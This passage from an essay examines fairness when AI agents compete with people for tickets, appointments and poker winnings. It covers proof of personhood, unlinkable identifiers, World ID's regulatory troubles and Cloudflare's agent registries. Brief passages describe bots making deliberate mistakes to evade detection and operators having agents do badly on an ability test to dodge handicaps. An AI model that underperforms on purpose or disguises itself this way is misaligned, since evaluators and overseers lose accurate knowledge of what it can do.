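Poker bots are good enough to be a threat. In 2019 the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm showed that their program, Pluribus, could beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Renting the computing power to train it would have cost about $150.

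Poker sites look for accounts that play too consistently, for too long, or too much like one another, and some have asked suspects to film themselves playing. In 2019 partypoker, a large site, said it had closed 277 bot accounts in about four months and confiscated roughly $735,000 to repay players who had lost to them. But a site can't count the bots it misses, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a group from Omsk, in Siberia, had built a bot business that lasted for years. Bots can make deliberate mistakes to look human, but this reduces their winnings, so detection helps honest players a little even when it misses a bot.

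Proof that a human is at the table doesn't solve the problem, because that person can make every click while following advice from software on a second screen. Sites ban this too, but they can't see the second screen. A casino can watch players and take away their phones, so serious players who want to be sure they are facing an unaided person may have to play there.

Poker sites have a conflict of interest like Ticketmaster's. They usually take a share of each pot, so they make money from bots as well as people. But people will leave if they think the tables are full of bots, so a site that plans to stay in business has more reason than a ticket seller to remove the bots.

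### Should a rule take ability into account?

Under Buterin's test, a mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design that it doesn't favour specific people. The theatre's race and its lottery both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. The remaining disagreement is over whether a fair rule should ignore differences in what people and their agents can do, or try to correct for them.

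Rules that ignore ability are easier to enforce, because the theatre doesn't have to judge anybody's agent and nobody gains by disguising one. It also doesn't need a list of agents that are too good, which would soon be out of date. And if the theatre slows Tom's agent for being fast, it isn't clear why it shouldn't also slow a customer who types quickly or has a better internet connection.

The argument for taking ability into account is that identical rules can have very unequal effects. Letting every patient check with a clinic as often as they like helps Tom a great deal but a bus driver hardly at all. We already accept such adjustments elsewhere. Golf handicaps let a beginner have a close match with an expert, and exam boards give some disabled candidates extra time.

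Stock exchanges successfully handicap firms in proportion to an advantage. They use coils of cable to equalize access within their data centres, so that a firm whose computer is next to the exchange's gets no head start over one across the room. In effect, the closest firm gets the most extra cable. Almost nobody objects, because distance is easy to measure and hard to fake.

A rule that gave stronger agents longer delays would depend on measuring each agent's ability, which is hard to do reliably. An operator could have its agent do badly on the test and well in the actual sale, much as some golfers lose on purpose to get a better handicap. A test of the model alone would also miss the user's instructions, which affect how well an agent performs. The rule would therefore mostly penalize operators that took the test honestly.

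A sensible compromise is to consider ability when choosing a rule but leave it out of the rule itself. A theatre can replace its race with a lottery because it knows that agents win races. In the example, agent users as a group then get about 950 fewer tickets. They can't fairly complain, since their claim to a ticket was never better than anyone else's. But the theatre should announce the change well before the sale. Buterin's warning against frequent changes to mechanisms applies here, because a theatre that rewrote its rules whenever it disliked the winners would be choosing the winners itself.

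Services can also help people who have weak agents or none. The clinic could let patients join the evening draw by phone, or give them a simple agent that enters them automatically. Someone with a strong agent could claim this help too, but with one entry per person, it wouldn't improve their chances.

### When skill decides

These redesigns all work by removing the advantage of being first. They help much less when the advantage comes from better judgement. If Tom's agent negotiates better than Ruth's, making both wait until Friday won't change who gets the better deal.

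A business can end haggling by setting one price for everybody. This helps people with weak agents, but it takes away discounts that some of them might have got, and the business may set the price high. Publishing what other customers paid is a milder step, and it might protect buyers with weak agents the way a known retail price seems to. But Ruth's old bike has no retail price, and if she and Tom want to haggle over it, there is no obvious way to make their agents' skill irrelevant.

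Some contests can leave part of the decision to chance. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small grants by lottery among applications that its reviewers judged good enough. A brilliantly written application is then no more likely to win than any other that passes review. A skilled agent can still get a weak project past the reviewers, so the lottery reduces the advantage of skilled writing but doesn't remove it.

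Employers can't go even that far if they want the best candidate and not just a good one. They could still ask finalists to do some of the work in the office, which would show what the candidates can do on their own. But if the job involves working with agents all day, an employer may well want to see the candidates work with their agents.

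## What do people lose if agents must be tied to verified humans?

A lottery with one entry per person is fair only to people who can prove they are one person. If the theatre accepts only World ID and Ruth lives 300 miles from the nearest Orb, neither she nor her agent can enter. If every shop refused agents not tied to a verified human, her agent couldn't even look up the price of a kettle.

### Who would be left out

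In November 2026 Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity said that World ID had more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person, according to Biometric Update. The in-person figure is the relevant one for a service that needs to count unique people. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025, so a site that required World ID's in-person verification would accept agents from about one internet user in 300. The share is probably higher among people who already use agents, but nobody has published that figure.

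World's coverage may also become more uneven. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company will focus on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and shrink in most of its other markets. Its early growth relied heavily on people in poorer countries, as Snow notes, and they may now find it harder to enrol. World also registers only adults.

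Government identity schemes reach far more people, but they also miss many. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, and that 3.3 billion had no government-recognized digital identity for use online. Many of the 850 million are children or aren't online, so not all of them would be using agents. But they also include refugees and stateless people, who might find an agent especially useful for filling in forms in a foreign language. Other people have documents but can't get to them, such as a woman whose husband keeps her passport.

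Government ID is also less useful to someone who manages another person's affairs. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rates existing infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partial at establishing whom an agent acts for. National ID systems don't show whether someone may act for a child or another adult, so a daughter who manages her father's bills through an agent might prove who she is and still be turned away. A Finnish service lets websites check such authority in real time, which would solve her problem.

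### What sites can learn by comparing records

Suppose Ruth's agent gives every site the same identifier, a scrambled version of her passport number. It books her an appointment at an addiction clinic, buys a book about divorce, and posts under an invented name in a forum for airline staff. The forum doesn't know who she is, but if it compares records with the clinic, it can learn her name, and the clinic can learn what she wrote. Being able to connect one person's actions across services through a persistent identifier is called linkability.

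Some businesses want to know who is behind an agent. The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents* describes a system from Sardine, a fraud-prevention company, that can give shops the person's device ID, network address, email and phone number. Shops have a legitimate use for these details. Under one of Visa's rules, a shop can win a dispute by showing that the same device or network address was used for two earlier purchases, and an agent in a data centre normally hides that evidence. But a phone number also makes it easy to match Ruth's records at one shop with her records at another.

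Websites can sometimes track a person even if she never gives her name. The EU's new digital identity wallets will let her prove she is over 18 without giving her name or address. But Desmarais explains in *Europe's Digital Wallets May Be More Traceable Than Intended* that the site also receives a digital signature and other technical identifiers, and two sites that compare these can see that they served the same person. The government could issue her many copies of the credential with different signatures, so that the wallet shows each site a new one. But if the government keeps a record of who received which copies, it can still help sites connect them. Newer cryptography could prevent this, but EU law doesn't require it.

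### A different identifier for each service

The theatre doesn't need an identifier that works anywhere else. It only needs to know whether the person behind this entry has already entered. A common design does this in four steps:

1. Ruth's phone picks a long random number, her secret. It sends the issuer a hash of the secret, a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original. Once the issuer has checked that she hasn't enrolled before, it adds the hash to a public list.
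2. When her agent enters the lottery, the phone combines the secret with the theatre's name and hashes the result. This second hash is her identifier at the theatre.
3. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the secret behind this identifier also produced one of the hashes on the list.
4. The theatre checks the proof and looks for the identifier among earlier entries. If it finds a match, it rejects the new entry.

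If Ruth sends three agents to the theatre, all three get the same identifier, because her secret and the theatre's name always give the same hash. The clinic has a different name, so her identifier there is different. The clinic and the theatre can't match the two identifiers, even with the issuer's help.

The secret has to be random. If the phone used Ruth's passport number instead, the government that issued the passport could run every number through the same calculation and find hers.

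AgentKit seems to protect her less. Each site looks up her agent's wallet in the same public register, so sites that compare records would apparently find the same identifier for her. Registering a second wallet wouldn't help, because it would lead back to the same entry.

Even with a perfect proof, other traces remain. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists network addresses, cookies, account details and timing. If the theatre posts the tickets, it also has Ruth's address. And if her agent runs on its operator's machines, the operator sees that she uses the clinic, the bookshop and the forum, even if the sites can't find this out from one another.

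Unlinkability can also let one person be counted twice. If Ruth loses her phone and enrols a new secret, the theatre won't recognise her and may give her a second entry. The issuer can remove the old hash from its list, but it can't tell the theatre which earlier entry was hers.

### What regulators objected to in World's enrolment

An issuer also has to check that each person enrols only once, and authorities in several countries have objected to how World does this with its iris scans.

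| Place | What the authorities did | Main objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | The government suspended scanning in August 2023, and the High Court ordered World to delete the data in May 2025 | No prior assessment of the privacy risks, and payment in tokens that undermined consent |
| Spain and Portugal | Regulators temporarily halted scanning in March 2024 | Scans of minors, too little information, and no way to withdraw consent |
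| Hong Kong | The privacy commissioner ordered World to stop in May 2024 | Unnecessary collection of face and iris images, which World could keep for up to ten years |
| South Korea | The regulator fined World about 1.1 billion won in September 2024 | Poor notice of why World collected the data, how long it would keep them and that it sent them abroad |
| Germany | Bavaria's regulator ordered a proper deletion procedure in December 2024 | No sufficient legal basis for some earlier data |
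| Brazil | The regulator barred payment for scans in January 2025 | Payment that could distort people's consent |

Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reports that Kenya's data protection office has since confirmed the deletion. World appealed the Bavarian order. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* still listed all seven jurisdictions as places where World was banned or facing enforcement. World now plans to concentrate on five countries, including Germany and South Korea, so not all of these actions shut it out.

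Most of the objections concern how World recruited people and handled their data, and a more careful issuer could avoid them. Deletion is harder to avoid, because an issuer must keep something derived from Ruth's first scan to notice if she enrolls a second time. If she can have all of it erased, she can enroll again as a new person. World says it doesn't store names, images or biometric templates, and has argued that the data it does keep is anonymous. If courts disagree, European privacy law may be hard to reconcile with any biometric scheme that lets each person enroll only once in their life.

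### Buterin's two warnings

Buterin considered these schemes in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), published as World launched. He took the need for proof of personhood seriously but saw four risks in World's approach. Iris records could leak information, many people would live too far from an Orb, people could steal or buy IDs, and the company that makes the Orbs would have too much power. Even if the software were perfect, a hidden flaw in the hardware could let the manufacturer create any number of fake identities. He found no method that did well on every count, and suggested starting with biometrics and relying more over time on people vouching for one another.

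In 2024, World addressed part of this by publishing much of the Orb's software, moving people's images to their own phones, and splitting the iris codes between separate parties so that none held a whole code. These changes address privacy better than they address doubts about the hardware. Anyone can now read the published software, but a person standing in front of an Orb can't tell whether the device is running it.

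In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), where "ZK" means zero-knowledge, Buterin argued that unlinkable identifiers still leave some risks. Many people protect themselves by keeping several accounts. Ruth might post about travel under her own name and use another account to describe how her employer skimps on maintenance. If the forum allows one account per identifier, she has to give one up, even though the forum never learns who she is.

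He also pointed out that cryptography doesn't protect someone who can be forced to reveal her secret. A government or employer that has the secret can calculate her identifier at every service and find everything she did there. Governments already make demands like this. In 2025 the United States began requiring student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public. Ruth can now leave an account off the form and hope nobody finds it, but an official who had her secret could check for missing accounts.

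Services could answer the first objection by allowing more than one account. If the phone adds a number from 1 to 3 before it hashes the secret and the forum's name, Ruth gets three identifiers that nobody can connect, and the forum can still stop her from opening a fourth account. But the forum has to allow this, and one worried about abuse may prefer a limit of one. To protect against coercion, Buterin suggested that calculating an identifier could require the service's help as well as Ruth's secret. An official with only the secret would then learn nothing, but this too depends on services' cooperation.

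Another reply is that the alternative may be worse. Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials partly so that services wouldn't respond to AI deception by demanding everyone's legal identity. Cloudflare similarly argues for anonymous proofs on the grounds that sites already require accounts and block people who use shared connections, and that more will do so if nothing better appears. That is a good reason to prefer an anonymous proof to a passport scan, but it doesn't justify asking for either when a site could do without.

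### Who decides which people and agents count

If one theatre bans Ruth, she can go to another. But if every theatre accepts only one credential, its issuer can shut her out of all of them by refusing her the credential or revoking it. The issuer may do so by mistake, under government pressure, or because it has stopped operating in her country.

Companies that keep lists of approved agents have a similar power. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, agrees that agents should be identified by signed requests but criticizes how Cloudflare decides which agents to approve. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes entries that become inactive. Someone who runs her own agent at home may never send enough traffic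 to qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* adds that Cloudflare updates its block list of AI bots unilaterally while building its own AI business, and asks whether a competitor of one of its partners might end up on the list.

Cloudflare answers that others can do the same job. In October 2025 it proposed a format that lets anyone publish a list of agents' keys, so that websites can choose whose list to trust, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* (2025). Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe the company as "one option, not the whole stack" in *Building an open Agentic Internet*. An open format does make rival lists possible, but most site owners will probably never compare them, so the default setting Cloudflare chooses for its customers will matter more.

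A newer proposal would let sites approve visitors without identifying them. In June 2026 Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT. A site that already knows Ruth, perhaps because she has shopped there for years, would vouch for her with an anonymous token that her agent could show to other sites.

rud.is' *The open web doesn’t need another trust oligopoly* (2026) finds the cryptography sound but objects that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. It also predicts that an optional token will slowly become compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a site has 900 honest visitors and 100 abusive ones. If nobody has a token, one visitor in ten is abusive. If 800 honest visitors then get tokens and no abusive ones do, half of the visitors without a token are abusive. The 100 honest people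 among them haven't changed at all, but the site now has a much better reason to block them.

Those 100 might include people using the Tor privacy network or an unusual browser. Some useful software, such as crawlers that archive web pages or measure the internet's security, doesn't act for any one person and may have nobody to vouch for it. rud.is calls for many issuers, a right of appeal, an exemption for research and archives, and a promise never to penalize visitors for lacking a token. That promise would be the hardest to keep, because a site under attack will use any signal it has.

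Cloudflare recognizes part of this danger, and warned in April that systems that let visitors prove things about themselves can end up requiring that proof. It proposed judging such systems by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still get access to the web. This is a good test for the software people use, but a system could pass it and still require a passport from every user.

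### Asking for less proof

Site owners can get much of what they want without counting people. Privacy Pass, the standard behind many anonymous tokens, lets a visitor pass a check once, such as a puzzle, and then show tokens that nobody can link to that check or to one another. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day. They are a good way to let Ruth's agent read a page without making her solve another puzzle. But a token shows only that its holder passed a check, so one person can collect many. And if an issuer gives someone 100 tokens and she misbehaves after using two, it can't cancel the other 98. Cloudflare is working on newer kinds that could show that someone has a good history with a service without revealing who they are.

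Deposits can discourage abuse without checking identity. A clinic could hold $20 and keep it if the patient doesn't turn up. But this is hard on people who don't have $20 to spare, and deposits do little to stop resellers who break no visible rule. If a reseller makes $115 on each ticket and has a one in ten chance of losing a $50 deposit, the deposit costs him $5 on average.

Developers around Ethereum have designed a deposit that limits how often anonymous users can send requests. A user's phone picks a secret number s, which also unlocks the deposit, and fixes a new number a for each hour. Every request that hour must reveal one point on the line y = s + ax, with a different x each time and a zero-knowledge proof that the point is genuine. One point reveals nothing about s, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but two points determine the line. If the user sends two requests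 in the same hour, anyone can therefore work out s and claim the deposit. Because the limit applies to each deposit, a rich person can send more requests than a poor one by making more deposits, which may be acceptable for web searches but not for votes.

Where a service does need to count people, it can accept credentials from several issuers. Ruth can then try another if one refuses her, though some people may be counted twice. Buterin preferred this arrangement in 2025, but warned that any issuer whose share came close to 100% would bring back the problems of a single identity. He suggested that the cost of getting N identities should ideally grow in proportion to N². If one identity cost the equivalent of $1, three would cost $9, which Ruth might accept for her separate accounts, and a reseller's 50 would cost $2,500. No existing system has such a neat cost curve, but a mix of issuers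 might come closer than a single one, because the first credential is usually the easiest to get.

One issuer could verify people through others who know them. LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups for Trust* describes a project that combines personhood credentials with relationship credentials, as an alternative to a global biometric database. Somebody with no passport could ask colleagues or neighbours to vouch for her. However, someone who has just arrived in a country and knows nobody would struggle to get a credential, and a group of cheats could work together to vouch for people who don't exist.

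The simplest protection is to ask for proof of a unique human only where something is rationed. The theatre can let any agent look at the seating plan but ask for proof from those entering the draw. It could also take entries at the box office from people without a credential and check winners' names at the door against whatever evidence they can bring. Some people would enter both ways. If 200 of the 20,000 did, everyone else's chance of a ticket would fall from 5% to 4.95%.
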